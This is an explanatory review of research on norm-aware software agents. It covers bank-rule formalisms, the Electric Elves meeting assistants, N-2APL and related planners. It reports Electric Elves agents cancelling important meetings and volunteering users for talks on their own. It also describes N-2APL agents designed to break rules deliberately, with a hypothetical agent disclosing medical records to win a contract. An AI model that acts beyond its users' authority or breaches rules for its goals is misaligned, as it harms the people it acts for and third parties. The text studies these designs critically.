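The format of "obliged, permitted and forbidden" loses some of this detail. "The bank is permitted to charge a fee" could mean that charging breaks no rule, or that a charge creates a debt. A trainee with access to the accounts system could enter a £30 fee, but if the trainee lacks the bank's authority, the entry may not oblige the customer to pay. The same applies to a software agent, so the people who install one have to decide both which actions to allow and what its actions will count as.

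Legal wording also has to be interpreted before it can be put into the format. Liu and Dix give the example of a card holder who "must" pay within 25 days to avoid interest. They read this as leaving the holder free to pay or not until the due date, with interest owed afterwards. A program that took "must" literally would treat everyone who paid on day 26 as a rule-breaker, though the bank may be content to collect the interest. Following the legal scholars Layman Allen and Charles Saxon, Liu and Dix concluded that a machine should only help a person interpret such terms.

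Users can delegate only what lies within their own authority. For example, a manager whom head office allows to waive fees of up to £50 cannot have her agent waive a fee of £80. She delegates a duty, meaning a job to be done, but she remains liable.

"Liability" here has its everyday meaning of having to answer for what happens, not Hohfeld's, so the principle does not follow from his scheme. It rests on the comparison with a government and its ambassador, and on the idea that a machine is an assistant. The comparison is fair, and the case for software is stronger in one respect. An ambassador can answer for a mistake alongside the government, which can recall him and demand an explanation, but a program cannot pay damages, so only the people behind it can answer for its mistakes.

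But "the user" is often several parties. Suppose a supplier builds a fee agent, the bank installs it, a manager switches it on, and it wrongly charges a hundred customers. The bank presumably has to refund them. Whether it can recover the money from the supplier, or discipline the manager for not checking, depends on contracts and laws that Liu and Dix do not discuss. Who is liable is still an open question for agents built on language models. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) also analyses liability as a relationship between principals and the agents they delegate to.

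A principle about liability does not stop people from trying to escape it. Liu and Dix mention the member of staff who tells a customer "sorry I can't help, the computer says so". The customer then has to find somebody who will admit that the bank is still responsible for the decision.

### Vague conditions and unwritten norms

The overdraft example worked because it came with invented thresholds, which someone would have to supply for a real program. If the bank sets "unduly large" at £1,000, a customer who is £1,001 over has to pay the fee, while one who is £999 over may persuade the manager to waive it. The bank may have kept the phrase vague on purpose, so that a manager could take into account, for example, a house sale due to complete the next day. Choosing a number moves that judgement from the manager to whoever writes the rule. The agent could instead ask the manager about every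 doubtful case, but then it would save her less work.

Later work in organisational semiotics tried to build some of this judgement into the agent. In 2000, Joaquim Filipe and Liu proposed the EDA model, an agent design with separate components for beliefs (epistemic), obligations and authorisations (deontic), and values (axiological). Huang, Liu and Gulliver (2011), in *A normative approach to multi-agent systems for intelligent buildings*, used the model for agents that run heating, windows and air conditioning, and wrote the agents' rules in almost the same format as the 1997 paper.

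In one of their examples, a room is at 27°C, the air outside is at 25°C, and the occupants want 24°C. Because it is cooler outside, a rule obliges the window controller to open the window, which can cool the room to about 25°C at best. When the air outside is no longer cooler than the room, another rule obliges the controller to close the window and the air conditioner to take over. With these two short rules, the agents use electricity only for the last degree.

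The rule that sends the opening signal to the window has the condition "safe to open", which is as vague as "unduly large". Huang and colleagues note that a window may be unsafe to open or close during a fire or outside the building's opening hours, and say that the axiological component evaluates this. They do not explain how, so a programmer would still have to decide what counts as safe.

Someone must also identify the norms. Liu and Dix regard behavioural norms, which govern what people do, as easier to study than norms about how people perceive, believe and value things, because the effects of behavioural norms are easier to observe. Discretion, however, depends heavily on values. An observer can see that a manager waived a fee, but not how much weight she gave to the customer's loyalty. Liu and Dix accept in their conclusion that norms can be implicit and specific to a culture, and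 that people can model them only to a limited extent.

Huang and colleagues suggest gathering behavioural norms from operating documents, building managers, managers of the organisation and experts. This should find most written rules, and some unwritten ones if the experts think to mention them. People can still make mistakes when writing the rules out. In the published example, the rule for closing a window applies "whenever the window is closed", which is presumably a slip for "open". A human caretaker would correct the error without noticing it, but a program following the rule literally would try to close only windows that were already closed.

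Turning policies from ordinary language into a formal model has remained difficult, and Roshankish and Fornara, at the Università della Svizzera italiana, call it "a demanding task". Their method helps people identify the elements of a norm that they need to consider. It addresses policies that somebody has already written, so it leaves out the norms that an experienced bank manager follows without a rule book.

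### Conflicting rules

The two internal rules about overdrafts, one for small excesses and one for unduly large ones, may conflict if the bank has not set out whether to measure an excess in pounds or as a proportion of the limit. Suppose a long-standing customer with a limit of £20 goes £45 over it. The excess is small in pounds but more than twice the limit, so one rule may oblige the manager to charge a fee and the other may forbid it. The 1997 paper does not specify which rule would prevail. A person would probably see that a £45 excess is not worth annoying a good customer over, but a program would need to be told which rule to follow.

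The EDA model offers a partial answer. Filipe, in *Multi-Agent Systems in Intelligent Pervasive Spaces*, separates the obligations an agent has from those it knows about and those it decides to act on. He writes a duty as Oₐᵇ(p), meaning that agent *a* ought to bring about *p* on behalf of *b*. In the overdraft example, *a* is the manager, *b* is the bank and *p* is that the customer pays a fee. The duty becomes what he calls a demand when the agent also believes that it has the duty:

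Oₐᵇ(p) ∧ Bₐ(Oₐᵇ(p))

A manager who has not read this week's circular from head office may have a duty without a demand. The distinction helps decide who was at fault, since ignoring a rule is different from never having received it.

Demands may conflict with other duties, and an agent may also ignore a demand and accept the sanction. It settles conflicts by comparing values, and acts on a set of intentions, which Filipe defines as goals that do not conflict and that the agent believes will give it the highest value overall. Like Liu and Dix, Filipe still holds the human users or organisations for which the agent acts ultimately responsible for its behaviour.

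Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to a building that has to reduce running costs and keep its occupants comfortable. At 18:00, a central agent sends an order to switch off the air conditioning. A local agent, which controls one zone, compares the weight attached to that order with the requests from people in the zone. During an important meeting, the air conditioning may stay on for a while despite the cost.

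This improves on a list of rules with no way to resolve conflicts, but the outcome depends on the weights. If comfort counts for 0.7 and cost for 0.3, the meeting stays cool. With the weights reversed, the room warms up at six o'clock. Huang and colleagues give no weights and do not explain who should choose them, and a tenant who pays the electricity bill may disagree with one who attends the meeting. For the bank, someone would have to put a figure on a customer's goodwill and compare it with a £30 fee. Experienced managers make that comparison every day, but few could state the figure, so the difficulty of eliciting norms also applies to eliciting weights.

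### Evidence from use

The 1997 paper reports no trial. Liu and Dix did not build an agent with their format or ask bank managers whether the rules described their work. The journal version uses its insurance claim "for illustration", and its abstract mentions no measurement. Such a case study can show that a format can express an office's rules, but not that an agent following them would make acceptable decisions or that staff would trust it.

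Later researchers moved closer to working software. In *Organizational Semiotics*, Filipe and Cordeiro proposed combining norm analysis with a formal logic and agent programming to model virtual enterprises, which are alliances of companies that work together through networks. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier building-control system, MASBO, which used the EDA model to balance energy use against occupants' productivity. They criticise it for taking little account of the building's overall goals. They propose a framework to replace it but report no results from a building.

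Few organisations seem to have taken up methods of this kind. In *NOMIS*, Cordeiro, Filipe and Liu (2010) acknowledged that "soft" approaches to information systems, which give people and organisations more weight than the technology, had not succeeded, citing their low rate of adoption. They thought that better theory, modelling and technical design might help. The overdraft example suggests that the distinctions between framing norms, meta-norms and discretion are useful for finding gaps in a set of rules, and low adoption does not show that they are wrong. But Liu and Dix had no evidence about what happens when an agent uses discretion on behalf of real colleagues, who may disagree with its choices.

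## Electric Elves, assistants that managed a research group's meetings

From June to December 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute used a system called Electric Elves, in which software agents made decisions on behalf of the group's members. Each member had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which ran day and night. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, report ten users. Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues (2002), in *Electric Elves*, give the usual number as nine and mention a few more agents for shared jobs such as tracking visitors' flights.

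The project was meant to study how software agents coordinate with each other. According to *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), privacy, the social norms of the office and adjustable autonomy became research problems that nobody had anticipated. An agent with adjustable autonomy varies how much it decides alone, handing some decisions to a person and sometimes taking them back.

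### What each Friday did

Friday worked out where its user was from her calendar, her computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and, outdoors, a GPS receiver attached to a handheld computer. If she seemed unlikely to reach a meeting on time, Friday could ask her whether to delay it, cancel it or let it go ahead without her. If she didn't answer, Friday had to decide. It then notified the other Fridays, which notified their users. *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace*, from USC's Viterbi engineering school, describes a day when Milind Tambe, the team leader, got stuck in traffic while driving to the airport to collect a visitor. His agent detected from the GPS data that he would miss a meeting and dealt with it without his intervention.

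The agents also ordered lunch by fax and chose who would speak at the weekly research meeting. They chose the speaker by auction, with each user's Friday agent reporting whether the user was able and willing to present. The team leader could make the choice himself, partly because agents that each bid properly might still pick the same person week after week.

All the Fridays used a shared model of teamwork, which included the norm that people should arrive at a meeting together. This norm doesn't settle how long five people should wait for a sixth, or whether an assistant may cancel a meeting with the boss, and Friday needed an answer to both questions.

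### A first version that learned from its users

Whenever a decision came up, the first version of Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether to make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program, C4.5, turned the answers into two decision trees, which are sets of questions that lead step by step to a conclusion. One tree selected an action, and the other determined whether Friday would take it without asking. Liu and Dix would have had the user approve the inferred rule itself, whereas Friday's users answered questions about individual cases and C4.5 generalised from them.

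Early tests went well, but when the second tree said to ask, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely. Colleagues sat in the meeting room because the absent person's agent was still waiting for her reply. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday followed the first tree anyway.

This version made some serious mistakes in daily use. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division and volunteered Tambe for a talk he did not want to give. David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everybody else.

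Scerri and colleagues blame the cancelled meeting with the director on overgeneralisation from the training examples. Suppose a user has told Friday to cancel 30 routine meetings when she was away, and has never yet been late for the director. The rule "cancel when she is away" fits every example. Nothing in the data shows that the director is different, and a learner that only counts mistakes would treat offending the director as no worse than needlessly cancelling a coffee. With enough examples the trees might have picked up the special cases, but Scerri and colleagues thought this would take a very large amount of data. A person meets the director too rarely to supply it, and each mistake made while learning would have serious consequences.

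The time limit made things worse. The second tree had learned to send a decision to the user when her earlier answers suggested that she wanted to make it herself, but if she did not reply in time, the agent made it anyway.

### Planning when to ask

In the second version, Friday planned a sequence of actions instead of choosing between asking the user and acting alone. The researchers called this sequence a transfer-of-control strategy. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again, and finally decide alone. Earlier researchers had also compared the expected value of asking with that of acting, but they generally assumed that the user would answer promptly.

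Expected value is the average result of a choice, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. For the simplest useful strategy, which is to ask and then act alone at time *T* if there is no reply, it is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Qᵤ(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Qₐ(T) − W(T)]

The first part covers cases where the user replies in time. P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, Qᵤ is the value of the user's decision, and W(t) is the harm to colleagues from waiting until then. The second part covers cases where she doesn't reply in time. S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by *T*, and Qₐ is the value of the agent's own decision, which is usually lower because the agent knows less. Qₐ also includes the harm from mistakes, so it falls sharply when the meeting is with the director.

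Postponing the meeting changes the waiting cost. If Friday postpones by *D* minutes at time *d*, the colleagues have already lost W(d), and afterwards the cost builds up as if it were *D* minutes earlier. For a decision at a later time *t*, the total is:

W(d) + W(t − D) − W(d − D) + C

*C* is the cost of the postponement itself, since it disrupts other people's afternoons.

### A late arrival worked through

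Suppose Lena is due at a meeting at 3.00 and is stuck in traffic. All the numbers in this example are invented. Friday asks her at 3.00 what to do. Until she replies, there is a 40% chance in each five-minute period that she will. For simplicity, every reply arrives at the end of a period.

Lena knows whether she will make it, so her decision is worth 40 points. Friday guesses right 60% of the time. A right guess is also worth 40 points and a wrong one loses 35, so its decision is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 35 = 10 points on average. Her colleagues lose 4 points in the first five minutes of waiting. The loss doubles with each further five minutes, so they have lost 12 points in total after ten minutes. Friday can also postpone the meeting to 3.15, which deducts 6 points, and her colleagues then go back to their desks and lose nothing more until the new start.

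| Strategy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone at 3.00 | 10 − 0 | 10 |
| Ask, then act alone at 3.05 | 0.4 × 36 + 0.6 × 6 | 18 |
| Ask, then act alone at 3.10 | 0.4 × 36 + 0.24 × 28 + 0.36 × (−2) | 20.4 |
| Ask, postpone at 3.05, act alone at 3.15 | 0.4 × 36 + 0.24 × 30 + 0.144 × 30 + 0.216 × 0 | 25.9 |
| Ask and wait, with costs rising for an hour | (as above, for every later period) | about −118 |

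In the fourth row, Lena replies by 3.05 with probability 0.4, which gives 40 − 4 = 36 points. If she replies at 3.10 or 3.15, her decision is worth 40 − 4 − 6 = 30. In the remaining 21.6% of cases Friday guesses, and the value of its guess equals the points deducted, leaving zero. The average is 25.9 points, the highest of the five. But if postponing took off 20 points instead of 6, as it might with a full lecture theatre, the average would fall to 17.5, and Friday would do better to ask and then act alone at 3.10.

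Waiting indefinitely is by far the worst choice, even though Lena's judgement is four times as valuable as Friday's. Scerri and colleagues found the same with their own estimates. For a small meeting, with an active participant who was in her office, acting alone scored 14.8, asking and then acting scored 41.9, and asking and waiting scored −277. Adding a delay between asking and acting raised the score only from 41.9 to 42.05, because people at their desks tend to answer quickly. A delay generally helps most when a reply is neither almost certain nor very unlikely.

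### From a formula to a working agent

The formula treats Lena's chance of replying as fixed, but it can change as she moves around. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a question on their workstation and about an hour on the handheld. They took about two days to decide whether to give a talk. The researchers therefore built the same costs and probabilities into a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations an agent may be in, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. Standard algorithms then work backwards from the possible outcomes to find the best action in each situation.

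Each meeting had 2,800 possible situations, which differed in details such as the time, the user's location and whether she had replied. Chalupsky and colleagues describe one resulting plan. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the start, the agent asks her what to do. At the start time it waits. If she is still missing five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without her approval.

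This dealt with the earlier mistakes fairly directly. Wrongly cancelling a meeting now carried a large penalty, so Friday would ask before cancelling. One long delay scored better than many short ones, and the researchers made the penalty for a fourth delay infinite, so no agent could move a meeting 50 times again.

The designers still had to choose the weights, including how much ten minutes of a colleague's time was worth. Huang and colleagues left the same problem open with their weights for comfort and running costs. Scerri and colleagues at least tested how much the choice mattered, by changing one weight at a time and counting the situations in which Friday would ask, delay or announce a decision. Small changes made little difference near the values they had chosen but could change the plan a great deal elsewhere, especially when the weight was the value of holding the meeting without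 the user.

As delays became more disruptive, Friday at first asked its user in more situations, and then in fewer. The agent can safely order a delay that would cause almost no disruption, and can be confident that it should not order one that would cause a great deal, so interrupting the user to ask is worthwhile only in the cases between.

The planning was not always necessary. The auctions for talks followed much the same pattern every week, and when the researchers tried replacing the planner with three lines of code, the auctions closed at nearly the same times. But in a simulation with randomly generated groups of decision-makers, 70% of cases had a best strategy that handed over control more than once.

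### Rules that a high score cannot override

A planner of this kind treats a norm as a penalty in its scoring. The agent loses a set number of points for keeping five people waiting, and will keep them waiting if it expects to gain more points than it loses. Users wanted some things settled regardless of the score. Some did not want meetings moved to lunchtime at all, and would have found it hard to express that preference in points.

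Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, therefore added constraints that the planner must obey. The title refers to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law forbids robots to harm people. They argued that people who deal with agents want guarantees of safety, possibly beyond what the designer's idea of the best plan provides. There are four types of constraint:

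- A forbidden state is a situation the agent must never bring about, such as a meeting at 12.00.
- A forbidden action is one the agent must not take in a given situation. Some users forbade everything except asking when they were in their office at the time of a meeting, because they knew they would answer.
- A required state is one the agent must eventually reach.
- A required action is one the agent must eventually take in a given situation.

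Formally, a plan must have a probability of exactly 0 of leading to something forbidden and exactly 1 of leading to something required. The planner discards every plan that fails either condition and picks the best of the rest. In the example above, if Lena's meeting had been at 11.45 and she had forbidden meetings at 12.00, the planner would have discarded the 15-minute postponement even if it scored 1,000 points.

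The planner also has to look ahead. If the constraints rule out every action in some situation, the planner treats that situation as forbidden, along with any earlier action that might lead to it. A guard can stop the agent only at the last moment, when there may be no good choice left, but a planner that knows the rule can avoid that position. In the terms used earlier, this is regimentation inside the agent's own reasoning.

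Pynadath and Tambe proved that their algorithm obeys the constraints within the planner's model of the office, but that model can be wrong. If the positioning receiver places a user in the car park when she is at her desk, a rule for when she is at her desk will not apply. Constraints can also bring back the delays of the first version. If a user forbids Friday to act alone and then ignores its questions, her colleagues have to wait, even though they had no say in her rule.

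The researchers merged all the users' constraints into a set of ten, more than any one user had been able or willing to write. Together, these removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the version of the planner that they tested, and cut the average number of actions open to the agent in each remaining situation from about 3.3 to 2.5. Planning was also 28% faster because there was less to consider. The constraints limited Friday's discretion but still left it many possible plans.

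### Seven months of use

The two main articles disagree about the number of meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents monitored nearly 700 over the seven months. Chalupsky and colleagues give 1,128, perhaps because they counted shared meetings differently. Of those, 285 were rescheduled, 230 by the agents and 55 by hand. Scerri and colleagues also found that for most users the agents made at least half of the delays. In both accounts, the agents did much of the rescheduling and people stepped in fairly often.

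After the planner replaced the decision trees, the agents repeated none of the serious mistakes. The remaining errors were typically minor, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent each other few emails about being late and no longer had to recruit speakers by email. Of the eight auctions that Chalupsky and colleagues list, the agents settled six. In one of these, the winning agent described its user as willing to speak but not capable of it. A person had to settle the other two auctions because of unusual circumstances, such as a visitor giving the talk.

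This is good evidence that the second version was better than the first, but weaker evidence that an ordinary office would want it. The users were a small research group that included the system's designers, who were more patient with it than most people would be. Nobody measured the time saved or compared the group with one that had no agents. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that users' subjective feedback makes it hard to tell whether a decision was the best one.

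Users still had complaints. They felt they had less privacy because their agents monitored their locations and posted them on a web page, though the page was popular because it saved people from having to hunt for each other. Some worried about the credit card numbers that the agents used to order lunch. Others began arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting. The agents were supposed to follow the group's norms about punctuality, but here they changed them by giving people a reason not to be even two minutes late.

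The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists a further breach of office norms as *Incident 44*. According to its summary, the agents revealed a ranking of employees' value that the system used to settle conflicts between meetings. Such a system would have reason to contain a ranking, because its planner needed someone to supply a figure for how much the user's presence added to a meeting. People in most offices have a rough idea of whose absence matters, but are too polite to put a number on it.

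None of these articles discusses who was liable for what the agents did. The question hardly arose in the director's case, because Tambe, whose agent had cancelled the meeting, also led the team that built the agent. An employee whose company had bought the same software would have had to apologise for a decision she had not made and did not know how to prevent.

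## N-2APL, a language for agents that weigh obligations against sanctions

In Electric Elves, designers and users built the office's norms into each assistant, but rules often come from another organisation, reach the agent when it is already busy, and carry penalties. N-2APL is a programming language for agents that face such rules. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (*Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, 2012) designed it so that an agent can compare a new rule with the work it has already taken on and, if it has to, break the rule and accept the sanction.

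Alechina and colleagues give the example of a researcher who has agreed to review papers for a conference that blacklists anyone who misses the deadline. Then a family emergency leaves too little time for both. Most people would deal with the emergency and accept being blacklisted. The group wanted a program to make the same decision quickly, even with many tasks to consider.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

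N-2APL extends 2APL, an earlier language by Mehdi Dastani. Both follow the "belief, desire, intention" (BDI) approach, in which a programmer describes an agent by what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and what it has committed to doing. In the program, a belief is a stored fact, such as "paper 12 is assigned to me". A goal is a situation the agent should bring about, such as "the review of paper 12 is submitted", and a plan is a series of actions meant to achieve the goal.

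The programmer writes the plans in advance and links them to goals with rules of this form:

κ ← β | π : *t*

If the agent has the goal κ and its beliefs include β, it may adopt plan π, which takes time *t*. In the review example, κ is that the review is submitted, β is that the agent has the file, and π is to read the paper, write the review and send it. The time *t* is new in N-2APL, and Alechina and colleagues assume it is fixed and known in advance.

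Some plans need the agent's full attention, so it can carry out only one of these at a time, though it can run other plans alongside. For example, a reviewer can't review two papers at once but can eat a sandwich while reviewing one.

### Rules with deadlines and sanctions

An organisation states an obligation in four parts:

⟨*c*, O(ι, *o*), *d*, *s*⟩

When condition *c* holds, agent ι must bring about *o* before deadline *d*, or the organisation imposes sanction *s*. Liu and Dix's format had no deadline or sanction. At the conference, *c* is that the organisers are collecting reviews and have assigned the paper to this reviewer, *o* is a submitted review, *d* is the start of the phase when authors hear the result, and *s* is being blacklisted.

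A prohibition has the same parts as an obligation, with F in place of O, but N-2APL agents handle only prohibitions that never expire. An agent incurs the sanction for a missed obligation once, but it incurs the sanction for a prohibition every time it does the forbidden thing. For example, a conference that prohibits papers longer than eight pages rejects each one it receives.

When the agent receives an obligation, it adds it to its goals with the deadline attached. It keeps prohibitions in a separate list and compares them with the effects the programmer has specified for each plan.

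The programmer also ranks the agent's goals and the sanctions it may face. An obligation takes the rank of its sanction, so an agent obliged to submit a conference review does so to stay off the blacklist, whatever the review is worth to the conference. Alechina and colleagues call an agent "social" if all its obligations rank above its own goals, and "selfish" if its goals come first.

This ranking gives only the order of goals and sanctions, not how much more one matters than another. Alechina and colleagues think it reasonable to say that lateness at a major conference is worse than lateness at an informal workshop, but not to say how many cases of lateness at workshops would be as bad as one at a conference. They therefore assume that a higher-ranked goal or sanction outweighs any number of lower-ranked ones.

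### How the agent chooses

Whenever the agent considers a new plan, it goes through the following procedure:

1. Take all the candidate plans, including any already running, in order from the highest priority to the lowest.
2. Drop a plan if one of its effects would break a prohibition that ranks above it.
3. If the plan can run alongside others, keep it if it can finish by its deadline, and start it now.
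4. If the plan needs undivided attention, put it in a queue of such plans, arranged by deadline. Keep it if it and every plan already in the queue can still finish on time, and otherwise drop it.

The test in the last step is that, for every plan *i* in the queue,

now + Σ *rⱼ* ≤ *dᵢ*

where *dᵢ* is the plan's deadline and the sum adds up the remaining time of that plan and of everything ahead of it.

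In this invented example, an office agent has three obligations at 9.00 and has to do them one after another. The obligations are listed in order of priority, with the worst sanction first.

| Task | Length | Due in | Would finish after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales report | 40 minutes | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | Keep |
| Contract check | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 40 + 30 = 70 minutes | Drop and accept the sanction |
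| Directory update | 20 minutes | 90 minutes | 40 + 20 = 60 minutes | Keep |

The agent writes the report, updates the staff directory and finishes at 10.00. It never starts the contract check, because the sanction would follow anyway and N-2APL assumes that late work has no value. A person would probably do the contract check second, hand it in at 10.10 and still have time to update the directory by 10.30. Or she would ask whether 10.10 was acceptable. The agent could ask only if the programmer had written a plan for doing so.

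Emergencies can produce odder results. Suppose that at 9.10 an urgent task arrives that outranks everything else, takes 15 minutes and is due at 9.30. The agent can't pause the report, because a running task that needs undivided attention must either continue or stop for good. It therefore abandons the report and does the urgent task. It then has time to finish the contract check by 9.55, but not to start the report again, so it incurs the worst of the three original sanctions. If it could have paused the report at 9.10 and resumed it at 9.25, it would have finished both the report and the directory on time.

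### What the proofs establish

Alechina and colleagues prove that the procedure always gives what they call a preference-maximal set of plans. The agent leaves out a plan only if the plan can't meet its own deadline, doesn't fit with plans of equal or higher priority, or would break a prohibition of equal or higher priority. They also prove that the running time grows with the square of the number of plans, so twice as many plans take roughly four times as long.

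A preference-maximal set isn't always the best one. Suppose three tasks with equally bad sanctions are all due in an hour. One takes 50 minutes and the other two take 25 minutes each. If the agent considers the long task first, it keeps that one and drops both short ones, incurring two sanctions instead of one. To avoid this, the agent would have to search for the best combination of tasks. Alechina and colleagues show that this search is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case.

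They also show which restrictions the speed depends on. For example, choosing between plans would become intractable if prohibitions could expire at a set time, so a company that bans staff from discussing its results until 9.00 on Thursday can't express the end of the ban in N-2APL. A plan also can't combine stretches that need undivided attention with stretches that don't, although much office work does.

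The assumption about time is probably the hardest to meet in practice. A program can estimate how long it will take to copy a file, but not how long a colleague will take to answer a question. Response times varied widely in Electric Elves. The proofs also take the ranking as given, so an agent will follow a bad ranking as closely as a good one.

### 2OPL and the GeoSense game

In 2012 N-2APL existed only as a specification. Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues built the first working version, described in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*. An agent that weighs sanctions needs an organisation that imposes them, so they connected N-2APL to 2OPL, a language for writing an organisation's rules.

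A 2OPL program contains facts about the current situation, rules for how actions change those facts, and norms. It runs in a loop, starting each cycle by monitoring the agents' actions and updating the facts. If a norm's condition now holds, the program creates an obligation or prohibition for a particular agent. It then checks for breaches, which occur when an obligation isn't fulfilled by its deadline or a prohibited situation arises. The sanction for a breach is a change to the facts, such as a lower score.

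The organisation and its agents communicate through a shared store of records. The organisation posts a new obligation there, and the agent concerned receives a notification. Other software is easy to connect because it only has to read and write records.

Dybalova and colleagues used GeoSense, a game that teams of people normally play outdoors with smartphones. A virtual truck carries radioactive waste around a real area, such as a park, and tries to avoid detection. Players called pursuers take radiation readings, which rise as they get closer to the truck, but the truck can drop some of its load to mislead them. A coordinator sees all the readings and directs pursuers by placing virtual coins on the map.

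The game's rules were in its server code, where agents couldn't read them, so the researchers restated them as norms. When the coordinator places a coin for a pursuer, the pursuer must take a reading there within 15 seconds or lose 300 points. The truck must stay out of certain areas and loses 500 points if it enters one.

In the sample program, the truck starts with 1,000 points and has the goals of reaching a particular square within two minutes and dropping some of its load within one minute. It ranks reaching the square first, avoiding the 500-point penalty second and dropping the load third. The truck will therefore cross a forbidden area and lose half its points if that is the only way to reach the square, but it will keep its load rather than cross one to drop it.

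This shows that the two languages work together and that an agent can break a rule on purpose. It is only a demonstration, and Dybalova and colleagues report no scores. All the players in this version were software. Each norm applied to a single agent, so the organisation couldn't yet make the pursuers jointly responsible for taking a reading and penalise the whole group if nobody did.

### Escorts that block a move

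Designers of electronic institutions take nearly the opposite approach. An electronic institution is a system in which programs from different owners deal with each other through fixed kinds of message, as in an online auction. The institution can't inspect these programs or rely on them to follow its rules. In *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues therefore require each outside program to communicate through a "governor", a program that the institution supplies. The outside program decides what to offer or accept, and the governor ensures that its messages follow the protocol.

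The protocol alone isn't enough because it may, for example, let a buyer leave the auction while still owing money. García-Camino and colleagues add norms that depend on what has happened so far. In their example, once a buyer accepts a seller's offer of a car for 1,200, the buyer is obliged to pay that amount and forbidden to ask to leave the payment room.

The system records attempts to send messages separately from the messages that take effect. The buyer can try to say anything, including "I'm leaving", but the institution's rules determine whether the attempt takes effect. Designers can write these rules to discard a forbidden message, impose a sanction, or both.

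If the institution discards the request to leave, the buyer can't weigh the debt against its other concerns, as an N-2APL agent could. But blocking the exit can't force the buyer to pay, and it works only while the buyer wants to leave.

The governor suits a market of strangers, where nobody knows how another owner has ranked the sanctions, but it is less suited to emergencies. An N-2APL reviewer can drop a review when a child falls ill, but a buyer whose owner urgently needs the program elsewhere stays in the payment room unless a designer has provided for an exception.

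### Adding up the cost of broken norms

Felipe Meneguzzi and others have worked on agents that score each plan by the norms it would keep or break. In *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, including Meneguzzi, give every norm a number. The agent gains points for keeping a norm and loses points for breaking one. It also loses points for the actions it takes, and it looks for the plan with the highest total.

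One example is an agent's plan to build a refugee camp. The agent gathers information about a site, clears the ground itself or hires another organisation to do it, and then builds the camp and its roads. A norm here restricts how the agent does something. It might require the agent to stay within certain map coordinates if it clears the ground itself. That norm doesn't oblige the agent to clear anything, and doesn't apply if it hires another organisation.

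Suppose the site is outside those coordinates, and that the agent loses 20 points for clearing the ground, 35 for hiring a contractor and 30 for breaking the norm (the numbers are invented). If the agent clears the ground itself, it breaks the norm and loses 50 points in total, so it hires the contractor. If it lost only 10 points for breaking the norm, the total would be 30, and it would clear the ground itself.

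Oren and colleagues treat a permission as an exception to another norm, and an agent can lose points for using one. For instance, an agent that uses its permission to build the camp further away than usual may lose some of the other parties' trust. This is realistic, since people who have permission to work from home every day may still hesitate to use it.

Norms conflict in this design when no choice of values satisfies all of them. One authority might require the camp to be within 8 kilometres of a river while another forbids placing it closer than 10. The agent then breaks whichever norm leaves it with the higher total.

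An agent that adds up penalty points chooses differently from an N-2APL agent when several small penalties together exceed a large one. In the earlier example, with tasks of 50, 25 and 25 minutes, suppose the penalty is 10 points for missing the long task and 6 for missing each short one. The agent that adds up points does the two short tasks, because it then loses 10 points instead of 12. The N-2APL agent does the long task, because it never gives up a higher priority for any number of lower ones. Most managers would probably agree with the first agent here.

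Oren and Vasconcelos acknowledge in slides for *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans* that their method of adding up values has exponential complexity, so the work can multiply with each extra choice. An agent can stop early and use the best plan it has found so far, but a better one may exist. Someone also has to supply the values. N-2APL uses a ranking instead, and it is easier to rank a blacklist below a family emergency than to put a figure on either.

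### When an agent may break a rule

The case for letting agents break rules is strongest when they can't obey them all. In the office example, no order of work would have met both 10.00 deadlines. An N-2APL agent misses the deadline with the milder sanction, whereas an agent that had to obey every rule would have no basis for choosing between them. The same applies to an agent that takes instructions from two organisations, neither of which knows what the other has asked for.

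Emergencies are a similar case, but what counts as one depends on who is judging. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues mention people who went out during a Covid lockdown because they felt they needed to see their family. Many of them would have said the visit was worth a fine, but the fine did not help anyone they infected.

The main objection to this approach is that a sanction measures the harm a breach does to the agent, which may be very different from the harm it does to everybody else. Suppose a company forbids sales agents to disclose customers' medical details and gives a formal warning to any that do. One agent could win a contract by sending a customer's details to a supplier, and its programmer has ranked winning the contract above avoiding a warning. The agent sends the details, even though the company didn't mean to allow disclosure in exchange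 for a warning.

N-2APL makes this worse because repeated sanctions don't add up. An agent incurs a sanction each time it breaks a prohibition, but if its goal ranks above the sanction, the hundredth sanction deters it no more than the first. With ordinary fines, ten breaches cost ten times as much as one, so the total eventually becomes a deterrent.

If the programmer ranks the sanction for disclosing medical records above every goal, no number of contracts can outweigh it, and the agent drops every plan that it knows would disclose them. The programmer can rank the sanction this high even though it is only a warning, because the ranking can reflect how serious the breach is. An agent can therefore weigh some rules against its goals and treat others as absolute. The sanction must rank strictly above the goals, since the procedure lets a plan go ahead if the two are equal.

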